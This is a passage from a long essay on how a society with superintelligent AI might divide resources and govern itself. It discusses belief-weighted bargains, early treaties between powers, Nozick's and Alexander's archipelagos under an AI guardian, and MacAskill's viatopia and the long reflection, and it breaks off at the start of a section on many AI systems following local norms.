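His example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the colour. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot do as well for both. Harsanyi's weighted sum is the special case in which the parties have the same beliefs, so the weights stay fixed.

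The effects of small differences in belief compound. If Alice assigns a probability of 60 per cent and Bob 40 per cent to each of ten independent events, and all ten happen, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's goes from 1:1 to about 58:1. If two nations started as equal partners, one could end up almost powerless because its forecasters were slightly worse.

The loser might regret this. Bob can accept that he was wrong about the camera and still think that his hunger matters as much as Alice's. A losing nation's grandchildren, who made no forecasts, would have an even stronger complaint. The bet may also have been a mistake from the start. The policy is better for both Alice and Bob only according to their own beliefs, at least one of which is false. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each has a true expectation of 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 each would get by sharing.

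Critch does not claim that Pareto optimality is enough to make a deal fair. An AI that served only Alice would also be Pareto optimal, and his theorem ignores what each party would get without a deal. It also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have nothing left to learn from one another. In practice, they might misreport their beliefs to gain more weight.

### Deals before anyone knows who will win

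Parties can also gain from uncertainty they share, even when they agree about the odds. Insurance works this way, and people have to buy it before they know whether they will suffer a loss. Forethought's article on whether to lock in early agreements applies the point to the United States and China before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

Suppose each power controls 10 units of resources today, and that without a deal one of them will gain a decisive advantage, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each has an even chance of winning, and utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each power 5,000 units, and both prefer it until one power's chance of winning passes the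 92 per cent threshold mentioned earlier.

Even when both powers would accept a particular deal, they might negotiate a different one. If they negotiate when one power already has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the Nash solution for these figures gives it about 88 per cent of the resources and its rival about 12. The weaker power still gets more than a thousand units, when its gamble was worth only 2.5, but the treaty is far from an equal partnership.

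Delay reduces the expected surplus from a deal even when the odds are even. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power has received the guaranteed amount it would value as much as its gamble. It is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 at 90 per cent and only 879 at 99 per cent. If both powers expect next year's news to make one of them a 90 per cent favourite, but don't know which, waiting will reduce the surplus by 3,784 units whichever power the news favours. Forethought proves that, under these assumptions, the powers should expect the surplus to shrink as long as their current odds are their best estimate of their future odds. The favourite has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the underdog can compensate it for signing now.

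The case depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Two powers with linear values would value the same gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an equal split, and would have no reason to sign. Linear parties can still trade with cautious ones. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it does not, with even odds. Annie cares only about her average payoff, while Bob's utility is logarithmic. Bob promises Annie 30 units in a boom, and she promises him 8 otherwise. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's prospects, which were worth as much to him as a sure 31.6 units, are now worth 35.5. The maximisers could insure the settlers on similar terms.

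People could even bet on moral questions. Someone who would want great wealth only if objective moral truths exist could make a bet that pays out resources in that case, with someone who doesn't care whether such truths exist. A trusted AI would judge the outcome. The parties would have to agree in advance on which model to ask and how to word the question, which may be harder than agreeing on the stakes.

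### Deciding too early

The obvious objection is that people would make enormous and perhaps irreversible decisions before they were wise enough to do so. Forethought worries that someone will later see that a deal was foolish given what they could have known when they signed. This differs from the ordinary regret of losing a bet, which is unobjectionable. Societies already stop children from taking on debt or signing long-term employment contracts to protect them from foolish deals. Most adults today may be in much the same position relative to superintelligent advisers.

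Russia in the 1990s gives some idea of how this could go. The government gave all citizens equal vouchers, each a claim on part of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. The traditionalists could easily make the same mistake. They want almost nothing from the stars, so they might sell their claims for the price of a new roof and leave their grandchildren with nothing to trade for the valley.

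Forethought proposes several safeguards for such deals. They might be open only to people who pass a test of understanding, and a cap might limit how much anyone can stake, say to 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. Courts can already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake. A later court, perhaps with AI advice, could void deals on broader grounds if a party had badly misjudged the terms.

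The cap looks the most robust of these because nobody has to decide who is wise. Whoever writes a test of understanding can exclude people whose values seem strange, and the traditionalists would be among the first to fail. If a court may later void a deal, losers will claim they misjudged the terms, and each side's promise is worth less to the other from the start.

A cap also reduces a treaty's value less than one might expect. Suppose the two great powers agree to share only a tenth of future resources, 500 units each, and leave the other 9,000 to whoever wins. At even odds, each then faces a gamble between 9,500 units and 500, which is worth about 2,180 guaranteed units to a power with logarithmic utility. That is less than the 5,000 from a full treaty but more than twenty times the 100 that having no treaty is worth to each, as long as something makes the winner hand over the loser's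 share.

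## Archipelagos of voluntary communities under an AI guardian

A bargain between value systems can give each a share of the universe, but it leaves open how people live within a share and what happens to someone who ends up in the wrong one. In an archipelago of voluntary communities, people would decide both for themselves, by choosing a community and leaving it if it doesn't suit them. The idea is older than the debate about AI. Its best-known version is "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

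### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick wanted to know what sort of world could be the best imaginable for every person in it. In his thought experiment, you can create a world and its people by imagining them. They have the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can leave for one they imagine, and the people there can do the same. Nozick calls a world an "association" if everyone in it may leave in this way. An association is stable if no member can imagine another that they would rather join and believe would last.

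This condition rules out a world in which you are an absolute monarch who exploits your subjects, because they would leave for a world just like it but without you. More generally, no group within a stable association could make all its members better off by setting up on its own. Game theorists use a closely related condition to define the *core* of a game, which is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members with its own assets.

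The same reasoning applies to what members receive. Suppose nine people produce 90 units and would produce 100 if a doctor joined. They won't give her more than 10, because above that they would be better off without her. If they offer her 4, another group that needs a doctor just as much can offer 5, and a third can offer 6. She can imagine as many rival groups as she likes, so the bidding continues until she gets about 10. Nozick concludes that each member of a stable association receives their marginal contribution, meaning what their presence adds for the others.

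People who all accept some other principle can live by it instead. In a kibbutz where everyone believes in equal sharing, the doctor takes the same share as the cook. But the principle needs unanimous support, because a doctor who stops believing in it can do better elsewhere.

Nozick offers this as an intuitive argument and does not prove that stable associations exist. Stability could fail if, for example, a community of n people had n² units of utility and divided them equally. Each member would get n, so everyone would keep leaving for a larger community. His rules also bar you from stipulating that the people you imagine prefer your world, or from giving them a past that you know will make them prefer it. Otherwise, you could imagine people who want nothing more than to be your slaves, and they would never leave. Nobody could create such people in 1974, but AI that can design minds or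 shape their wishes might make it possible.

### Filtering instead of designing

Nozick's real-world version of his model is a "framework" of many different communities, which people may join if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and reshape. He lists four ways it falls short of the model. People can't create the neighbours they would like, communities can attack or disturb one another, learning about other communities and moving to them takes time and resources, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

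Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that these differences weaken stability as evidence that a community is good. People stay in an imagined world because they can't think of a better one, but in the actual world they may stay because moving is expensive or because someone stops them from leaving. A settled population is therefore good evidence of a good community only if people could have left freely and at no cost. Bader finds Nozick's wider case for a minimal state inadequate, although he thinks it establishes some interesting results.

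Another of Nozick's arguments would apply even if a single kind of society were best for everyone. He doubts that any designer knows enough to work out what that society is and remake everything on its pattern, and he invites the reader to picture cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He prefers a filter, which usually takes less knowledge because people only have to recognise a bad society rather than describe the best one. Many communities try different patterns, people abandon or alter the ones they find defective, and others copy the successes. People can also revive a rejected idea when conditions change.

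A superintelligence might know enough to design communities. Nozick insisted that ideas must be tried out, "not merely simulated on a computer", but he was writing about the computers of his day. If a guardian could accurately predict how a community would turn out, people would have less need to learn from failed experiments. But its predictions would not settle which community was best for people who disagree about what makes a life good, and Nozick thought such disagreement was normal.

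He expected most utopians to accept the framework, whatever their vision. "Existential" utopians want a certain kind of community to exist for those who choose it, and can support the framework wholeheartedly. "Missionary" utopians hope to convert everyone by persuasion, and can support it too. Only "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern, must oppose it. The traditionalists are existential utopians as long as they only want their valley. The maximisers are harder to place, because they don't mind how other people live but do want the matter those people live on. They care mainly about the size of each island, which some bargain must settle before the archipelago is set up.

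### How much the centre may do

The idea's current name among people who write about AI comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Alexander starts with a problem in the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If "harm" means only violence and theft, the state must allow tobacco advertisements, even though they lead more people to smoke. If it also covers indirect harms, every faction can describe whatever it dislikes as a harm and try to ban it. He proposes that people who want stricter rules live together under them.

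He imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. There are separate islands for conservative Christians, social justice activists, libertarians, and dieters who don't want open boxes of doughnuts at work. A united government, UniGov, has an army to stop communities from invading one another. It also stops them from harming one another less directly, such as by emitting carbon, and prevents them from broadcasting to communities that don't want to hear.

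UniGov's most important powers concern people who want to leave their community. Anyone can walk into one of its embassies and get a free ticket to another community, and UniGov will destroy a city that tries to stop them. It regulates how communities raise their children and sends a teacher to tell every child about other communities. UniGov also runs a capital that admits everyone. If people benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes, UniGov may make them pay more tax in their new home.

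Some of these powers conflict. The traditionalists may decide how much contact they have with the outside world, but they must let a UniGov teacher tell their children about it.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The Liberal Archipelago*, had already used the same image for a looser arrangement. He argues that a free society should be an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, founded on freedom of association, rather than a hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities. As Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, freedom of association is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live with others by their conscience and beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs. An association's members set its rules and can enforce them, and those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. According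 to *The Inviolable Conscience*, a review in the *Mises Review* (2005), Kukathas clearly sympathizes with some forms of anarchism but does not rule out every role for a state.

| Design | What the centre does | What communities decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Stops communities from seizing one another's people or assets, and settles disputes that they can't settle peacefully | Their internal rules, which may include censorship or compulsory sharing |
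| Alexander | Does the same, and also limits indirect harms, arranges exit, regulates child-rearing and raises taxes | Whatever their charters specify for adults who stay |
| Kukathas | Has no place at the top of a hierarchy, though a state may have some role | Their own rules and how to enforce them, while members may leave |

Nozick would not let the centre redistribute wealth between communities, whereas Alexander suggests taxes for this purpose when he discusses communities that separate by race. They also treat distress about distant communities differently. Suppose the settlers learn that another community keeps animals in cruel conditions. Nozick's centre would not step in, because he holds that people are not harmed merely by knowing that others far away live in ways they find offensive. Alexander's UniGov would have to decide whether the settlers' distress was one of the indirect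 harms it exists to prevent.

A central authority with few powers has less opportunity to impose its own values, but it also does less for individuals. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that his theory doesn't protect it adequately. Nozick raises the opposite danger, that a central authority powerful enough to do its job would be hard to control. He calls this problem difficult and important but doesn't pursue it.

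### What a superintelligent guardian changes

A superintelligent guardian would shrink most of the gaps Nozick found between his model and the real world. It could watch for attacks with few resources and stop them early. It could tell people what life is like in other communities and move them there almost for free. Alexander admitted that we lack the vast empty land of his archipelago, but AI could open up other planets or build simulated worlds. It might even create companions for someone whose ideal community attracts too few members, although making minds to order would bring back the trick Nozick had to forbid.

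Better enforcement could also be gentler. UniGov threatens to burn a whole city because its limited information leaves it no other tool than a credible threat. A guardian that knew who was holding a woman against her will could free her directly. But to know this, it might have to watch every home in the traditionalists' valley, which they would see as the kind of outside intrusion they had moved there to avoid. A compromise might be to give each person a private way to call for help, and to investigate only when someone used it. The guardian would then miss people too frightened or too loyal to call.

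Cheap transport would remove only part of what keeps people in place. Alexander points out that Canada is near the United States, speaks the same language and has policies that many Americans prefer, yet almost no Americans move there. Moving between American states is even easier, but few people do it for political reasons. Their friends, families, jobs and property keep them where they are. AI could replace the job and the house, but people would still have to leave behind friends and relatives who didn't want to move.

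The nested federations of planets in *Liberalism Forever* are one AI version of the archipelago, with a centre closer to Nozick's than to Alexander's.

Another version sorts communities by their level of technology. It is modelled on how modern societies already live beside the Amish and leave uncontacted tribes mostly alone. Biological humans would keep places where AI does not disrupt their work and superintelligences do not govern. People with brain implants would found new cities in the desert or colonies in space, and AI systems and uploaded minds (human minds running on computers) would take more than 99 per cent of the territory that humanity eventually reaches. Biological humans would lose little, since their ships could not accelerate as hard or spread as fast anyway.

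People could move between these spheres, though more easily to one with more advanced technology than to one with less. Someone born into a community with the technology of 2020 might decide at 70 to go to the Moon for rejuvenation rather than die of old age. A low-technology community might refuse immigrants from a more advanced one. Some communities might ask the superintelligences not to reveal whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true, so that their mathematicians could work on it.

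The arrangement would suit the traditionalists, but it is difficult to start. The first person with a brain implant can't live in a city of people with implants, because there isn't one yet. The arrangement also can't satisfy everybody. People who think humans should leave other planets untouched would object to what happens there, however far away they live. A practice such as factory farming is a harder case. The guardian could let it continue on Earth and forbid it elsewhere, but it would then be enforcing a moral judgement.

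### When communities don't need their members

AI could also weaken the competition for productive members that Nozick and Alexander both rely on. Alexander expects oppressive communities to reform because their workers can leave. A factory that loses staff to a communally owned factory nearby will have to treat its remaining workers better. Nozick's doctor gets 10 units because the others produce 10 more with her than without her. If an AI system can do her job at almost no cost, the others lose almost nothing when she leaves, and no rival group has a reason to bid for her.

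A community's rulers could then ignore a threat to leave. They might even welcome departures if the people leaving had been consuming more than they produced. The guardian could still guarantee the doctor somewhere to go, but her threat to leave would no longer improve conditions for those who stayed.

Communities may want people for reasons other than work. The traditionalists need a congregation as well as farmhands, and no machine can replace a believer. Nozick notes that someone can gain a great deal from taking part in a community's normal social life without burdening the others, so a person who produces nothing could still be welcome. Competition for members would probably continue among communities that value company or shared worship. It would have the least effect where a few owners control many machines and want obedience or only the land.

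The guardian could restore some of the pressure by giving each person a share of resources that moves with them. If 1,000 people left a community of 10,000, the community would lose a tenth of its income from those shares, even if AI did all the work. People would have to be prevented from transferring their shares, because a community could otherwise demand them as a condition of entry and keep them when a member left. The shares would also give communities a new reason to recruit, including by persuasion that people cannot resist.

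### Evidence from communities that are easy to leave

Online communities offer a partial test, because members can usually leave instantly and start a rival group the same day. Alexander saw them as the beginnings of an archipelago. He observed that what he read already depended more on the moderation policies of the websites he used than on US censorship laws.

Online communities are not an encouraging example of self-government. *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life*, an essay on the design of social networks, describes an "implicit feudalism" on the most popular platforms. Administrators have nearly absolute power over their groups, and the platform company has absolute power over all the groups. Competition between groups is the main check on quality. The essay suggests that people who spend time in such communities may be learning to trust absolute rule and doubt their ability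 to govern themselves.

Easy exit seems compatible with very little say for those who stay. A member who can leave at once has less reason to fight for a vote, and an administrator has less reason to grant one. This doesn't make the members unhappy, and many may prefer a competent administrator to frequent meetings. But a community where someone lives with her family is much harder to leave than a gardening forum, so an administrator's absolute power would matter more there.

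Some founders of online communities hoped to escape human rulers. In *No Mods, No Masters*, Grimmelmann and Sobel (2025) examine the dream of replacing moderators' discretion with rules fixed in code. They call it a mirage and argue that bureaucracy in content moderation is inevitable. Parler, for example, was a social network that promised not to censor its users, but within weeks of becoming popular in 2020 it was removing vulgar and pornographic posts that American law would have allowed, as the journalist Mike Masnick recorded at the time. Facebook's first moderators relied on little more than gut feeling. By 2024 its parent company, Meta, reported about 15,000 people reviewing content, out of some 40,000 working on safety and security.

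These cases are striking but not a systematic sample, and a small group of friends can manage without a rulebook. They still matter for the design of a guardian, because its task looks simple, as Parler's did. Applying the rule "keep the peace and let people leave" would raise thousands of questions about what counts as an attack, a threat or a broadcast. A guardian would need detailed rules and a system of appeals to answer them consistently, even if AI did all the clerical work.

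### Objections to the archipelago

A LessWrong user writing as EverythingWrongWithSSC (SSC is Slate Star Codex, Alexander's blog) published a long attack on the essay. The critic first argues that a scheme that depends on a wizard's magic and empty islands can't support any conclusion about the real world. One commenter replied that no model transfers fully to reality, but that a good one makes important features of reality easier to see. Another took Alexander to be offering a way to judge particular decisions, such as whether California or Texas should secede, by whether they bring the world closer to an archipelago. Alexander himself doubted that the full scheme was practical but thought it worth moving some way towards it.

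The critic's objections to the scheme itself are stronger, and AI affects them in different ways. One concerns the size of communities. Even strict people tend to exempt themselves from their own rules, so any quarrel or looming punishment would drive someone to found a new island, until most communities had only one or two members. But communities have to be self-sustaining, which favours large ones, and people will put up with oppression in a place that produces the goods they want. AI removes these reasons to stay together if machines can supply one person on an asteroid as well as a city of millions. Nobody would then have to tolerate oppression to get goods, but communities would also lose the material need that holds them together. Some people would be happy with that, while those who need a large community to live as they wish, like the traditionalists, would have to rely on shared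 belief.

It is unclear who would volunteer for UniGov's defence army and who would control it. The critic finds no account of elections or of checks and balances, and suspects that the government's legitimacy comes only from its command of the army. Alexander also imagines the islanders as patriots who gladly pay taxes to a government they have no say in. An AI guardian would solve the smaller problem, finding volunteers, but would make the larger problem of control worse. Whoever captured an obedient guardian could have it carry out unjust orders that human soldiers might have refused.

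Alexander wanted to end the argument over which indirect harms justify a ban, but UniGov has to settle the same argument between communities. If one island's carbon emissions count as harm to another, someone will claim that its immigration policy, its wild parties or its experiments with AI count too. Distance between islands would help with the parties, but not with a community that built a dangerous weapon. A guardian that must prevent this in every community needs far more power than a night-watchman state.

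In the critic's darkest reading, which explicitly departs from Alexander's intentions, the islands would become a place to put unwanted people. Those with few skills, no home or an addiction could live there without disturbing anyone, while people in the capital made the real decisions. Under full automation, the worry would apply to nearly everyone, because few people would have skills that others still needed.

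People whom no community will admit are a problem for any archipelago, since a right to leave is worth little without somewhere to go. Nozick lets every community refuse newcomers. Alexander's answer is the capital, which must admit anyone who comes. The critic replies that the capital sounds much like the society we already have, and hopes only that it would be at least as good. With abundant resources it could be much better, and it would have to be if most people ended up living there. UniGov would then govern most people directly, and the capital's rules would matter more than any island's.

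## Viatopia and the long reflection as intermediate goals

An archipelago could be permanent, because its defenders need not expect people ever to agree about how to live. Viatopia also allows many ways of life, but mainly because nobody yet knows which future would be best, and society should stay able to find out. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the forum version of his essay *Viatopia*, compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but can tell that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

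### Neither a blueprint nor one repair at a time

MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopianism means trying to work out the ideal society and build it. The philosopher Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", means solving the most urgent problems one by one, without any large vision. MacAskill likens this second approach to climbing whichever hill you are standing on. You never go down into a valley, so you may never reach a higher hill on the other side.

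A reader called Simon asked when a viatopian and a protopian, or piecemeal reformer, would act differently. MacAskill gave an example a month later, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. People are dying of diseases that advanced AI could cure, so a protopian who takes urgent problems in turn might want to build it as fast as possible. A viatopian might accept later cures in return for a lower risk of a permanently bad future. A utopian might train the AI to follow classical utilitarianism and then hand over control. Wiblin pointed out that AI killing everyone would be an urgent problem too. MacAskill answered that protopianism offers no way to rank that danger against poverty or disease.

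This seems a little unfair to the reformer, who can compare expected deaths as well as anyone. The approach is weaker on harms that no one feels at first, such as a constitution that gives one family power permanently.

### Goods that serve any destination

Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and wealth. MacAskill suggests there are also *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

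A society with all of these could still head in a terrible direction, so he adds conditions for steering well. Many futures should remain possible. People should be able to reflect on their values and should want to. Public deliberation should favour better arguments over time, and decision procedures should help people achieve what they value. The structure should be hard to overturn.

The three groups would value the items on the list differently. All of them gain from a low risk of catastrophe. The traditionalists have no use for more technology in their valley, though they may want the guardian to have enough of it to protect them.

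Another reader, David Mathers, noticed that the essay does not mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill made this concern central in the interview. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views even after reflecting, and would reflect badly without equals to argue with. Some people who worry about extinction favour concentrating power, because if many actors could each release a deadly virus, it might be safer for only a few to hold power. The low risk on MacAskill's list may therefore be hard to combine with the wide distribution of power he favours.

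MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. No later title in *William MacAskill*, Forethought's list of his publications up to April 2026, contains the word "viatopia", although several later pieces address parts of the question, such as a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. In the interview, he cared less about his current answers than about the questions of how widely to spread power, which beings should hold it, when to make the biggest decisions, and by what procedure.

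### The long reflection

The best-known candidate for a viatopia is the *long reflection*, an idea that predates the term and that MacAskill and Toby Ord have both promoted. In it, humanity first makes itself safe and then debates what is worth pursuing before it does anything irreversible. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay, outlines the history that Ord expects. Humanity has been on "the Precipice", in constant danger of destroying itself, since 1945. If it survives, it can reflect, and it would set out to fulfil its potential only after that.

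The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda suggests that the long reflection might last tens of thousands of years and precede a decision such as whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be a tiny part of a history lasting billions of years. He now thinks superintelligence could make the process much shorter, and doesn't want to build a long wait into the idea of viatopia.

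*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives figures that show how short the long reflection might be. All human thinking to date amounts to roughly 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thinking a million times each second. But Stefan Torges of Forethought, in *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026), holds that AI "cannot speed up becoming". If people's values change partly through living with the results of their choices, fast computers can only partly speed up the reflection. For example, nobody can learn in an afternoon what it is like to belong to a society whose members have all lived for 500 years.

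### Pluralism as a way of finding out

MacAskill allows that Nozick's framework and Alexander's archipelago could both be viatopias. In his own version, a "morally exploratory world", people's free choices would let the best societies win out over time. Nozick also hoped that people would abandon bad communities and copy good ones, but his case for the framework doesn't require this process to finish. For a viatopian, variety is useful because it helps society discover what is good, and that reason may no longer apply once people agree on what is good.

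A viatopia's guardian would therefore have more to do than an archipelago's. If a bargain gave the maximisers a thousand uninhabited galaxies, an archipelago's guardian would have no reason to object to their converting all of them at once. A viatopia's guardian might have to stop them, because the conversion would close off every other use of those galaxies. The guardian would also have to encourage reflection, whereas Nozick's centre leaves people's opinions alone.

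This is awkward for the traditionalists, who don't regard their way of life as an experiment. MacAskill mentions believers who would think it wrong even to consider giving up their faith. Future technology might let them shut out rival ideas completely, or alter their own minds so that they never entertain such ideas. If the guardian allows this, part of humanity leaves the reflection for good, but if it forbids this to keep the traditionalists' options open, they lose control over their own minds.

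Their safety would also depend on the inquiry's outcome. If everyone else concluded that a closed religious upbringing harms children, a guardian that had protected the valley only because the question was open would no longer have a reason to protect it. MacAskill's preferred route to a good future makes this less likely. He doubts that most people would converge on the right values, and puts more hope in compromise, where groups that still disagree trade with one another. The valley would probably survive such a compromise because the others would give up so little to preserve it, but the traditionalists might reasonably prefer a guarantee that would hold even if the others had to give up more.

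### Whose near-best future?

In a note, MacAskill precisely defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge today.

If this outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with an even chance of each has an expected value of 50, so it counts as a viatopia. A society certain to end up at 50 also counts, although few people would describe it as on track for a near-best future. For moral views that reject such numbers, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society with an even chance of extinction would fail this test.

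The definition needs a ranking of futures but doesn't specify which one, and an "outcome" includes the whole history that leads to it. So someone who thinks a good future can't begin with a dictator seizing power can rank every such future low.

Each group can apply the definition using its own ranking, but the groups won't always agree on which societies qualify. These examples assume that each group's best feasible outcome gives it everything it wants. If the settlers are sure of 1 per cent of all resources and the maximisers of 99 per cent, both will consider their society a viatopia. If the maximisers who want happy minds instead share everything equally with the shrine-builders, each side gets exactly half of what it wants, which only just qualifies. If a third group with linear values joins on equal terms, each group expects a third, and none would call the result a viatopia unless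 it hoped to convert the others or to find a use of resources that served several values at once.

Wiblin asked whether the concept was slightly vacuous. MacAskill accepted that it was not very substantive and described it as a framework for organising thought. Mathers asked why, if people are bad at describing utopia, they would be any better at describing viatopia. The example of the lost adventurers is a good answer for some items on the list, since one needn't know the best future to know that extinction would prevent it. It is a poor answer for items such as a debate in which better arguments win, because designing one requires some idea of which arguments are better.

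### The price of waiting

Keeping options open is useful only if the society lasts long enough to use them. Suppose people must choose between two futures, one worth 100 and the other worth 0. If they choose now, they are as likely to be right as wrong, so the expected value of choosing is 50. If reflection would raise their chance of being right to 90 per cent, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of ruin in the meantime is below about 44 per cent.

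Ord put the risk of extinction this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, a reflection of just over three centuries would cancel its whole benefit. A reflection of 10,000 years would be worthwhile only if the risk fell below about one in 170 per century. Advocates of a long reflection therefore want humanity to become safe first.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that humanity cannot first make itself safe and only then reflect. Ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the kind of decision the reflection was meant to examine. So is whether to enhance human minds so that they can reflect better.

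Competition is a further difficulty. If the first group to reach the stars could keep them, each group would be tempted to leave early, especially if it expected others to do the same. The essay concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, likewise objected that preventing irreversible change would take far more intrusive global coordination. A commenter on the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replied that Hanson, an economist, doesn't much want the far future to be good by present values. That may explain why the goal doesn't attract him, but its supporters still have to say who would enforce the wait.

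*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that limits on physical progress, though meant to protect reflection, could also undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A reflection lasting 10,000 years would span about 500 generations, and most of them would give up benefits for descendants they would never meet.

Tristan Katz, another reader of MacAskill's essay, thought the priority should be delaying superintelligence until it is safe, and that hopeful visions might mislead people. Jonas Hallgren replied that the case changes if nobody can stop superintelligence, and that people act more easily on a positive goal than on a warning. A viatopian can accept both points, since a delay would keep options open.

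Waiting fits less easily with early deals, which lose most of their value once the parties know who is likely to win. MacAskill lists the timing of major decisions as an open question and sees arguments on both sides. People can avoid part of the conflict by deciding early *who* will control resources and later *what* to do with them. The long reflection needs such an early deal, because a power that already expects to win has little reason to join a pause.

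MacAskill and Wiblin compare this to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The delegates locked in a method that allowed debate and change, which is very different from locking in a royal family. But the Constitution also protected slavery, and enslaved people had no part in making or amending it. A settlement about who controls the galaxies could be just as hard to change for anyone it left out, including people and AI systems that don't exist yet.

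### Markets and selection instead of reflection

Some critics think society doesn't need a special period of reflection. Simon proposed markets as the route to viatopia. In his proposal, governments would prevent any one superintelligence from becoming a monopoly and tax activities that harm third parties. A good future would then emerge without anyone designing it. He appealed to the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he took to suggest that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

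Ord replied that this is a common misconception. The first theorem shows only that the result is Pareto efficient, which can be true of a world with one very rich person and billions in poverty. Under the second theorem, a market can reach the best efficient outcome, but only after a transfer of wealth that may have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, but maintained that it was still better to start from existing institutions than from scratch.

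Goldstein and Salib make a similar case at length. They call viatopia and the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because both sound liberal in the abstract but risk becoming illiberal in practice. They compare longtermists to Marx, who correctly saw that early industrial wealth was gathering in a few hands but didn't foresee how markets and democracies would respond. Rockefeller's early lead in oil, for example, did not last. They argue that if someone claimed most of space first, trade would still move resources to whoever valued them most, and hoarding them would encourage others to invent substitutes.

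Their argument gives good reason to doubt that every early advantage is permanent. But the American government could break up Standard Oil because it was stronger than the company, and it might not be stronger than the first owner of a superintelligence. A market also measures how much people value something by what they will pay. Because the maximisers want every galaxy they can get, they would keep bidding long after the settlers had stopped, whether or not the maximisers' project was worth anything.

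Simon also suggested copying evolution, with many types of civilisation, a source of new variations, and selection that favours civilisations whose members fare well. Competition may favour different traits, so someone would have to design the selection. The designers would need to know what counts as faring well, which is one of the questions people were supposed to reflect on.

### Who decides that reflection is over?

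If everyone must agree before the reflection ends, the traditionalists can prolong it forever by refusing to take part. If a majority is enough, the largest group can stop the debate as soon as it is ahead. A fixed date is harder to manipulate, but people may not have learned enough by then. The guardian could decide, but it would need some way to tell whether people had reflected well.

Wei Dai, another reader of MacAskill's essay, doubts that anyone has one. He argues that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good, that most seem to lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that many adopt moral views partly to gain status. He thinks viatopia may require a breakthrough in *metaphilosophy*, the study of how to do philosophy, so convincing that everyone accepts it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that more time to think won't be enough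 if humans are unsafe as overseers of powerful AI. Even agreement might not change what people do. MacAskill observes that many people accept the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity but don't act on them.

There may also be no single answer to find. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some real goods are incompatible. No state has lived up to the classical ideal without violating Christian morality, and people have argued for two thousand years without reconciling the two.

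A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests avoiding the problem by never ending the reflection, so that every answer stays provisional. This would protect people from settling on a mistake that looks like wisdom, but the maximisers could never use their galaxies for anything they can't undo. A less drastic arrangement, in line with MacAskill's hope for compromise, would let each group stop reflecting when it chooses and commit only its own share. Nobody would then have to declare the reflection over for everyone. The guardian would still have to stop commitments that damage other people's shares, and a group that stopped too early could bind its own descendants to its mistake.

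## Many AI systems under local norms instead of one guardian

A viatopia's guardian would have to judge which commitments go too far and perhaps whether people have reflected well. Some writers don't want any single system to have that much authority, so they propose many AI systems, each serving a particular role or community and following norms that the people it affects could accept.

### From preferences to roles

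Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach this view by arguing against AI that satisfies preferences. Their argument starts with one person and works up to society.

It begins with the claim that a person's choices don't reveal a utility function. AI researchers often assume that people choose roughly what they want, with some random error, so that the probability of a choice c is proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of c)

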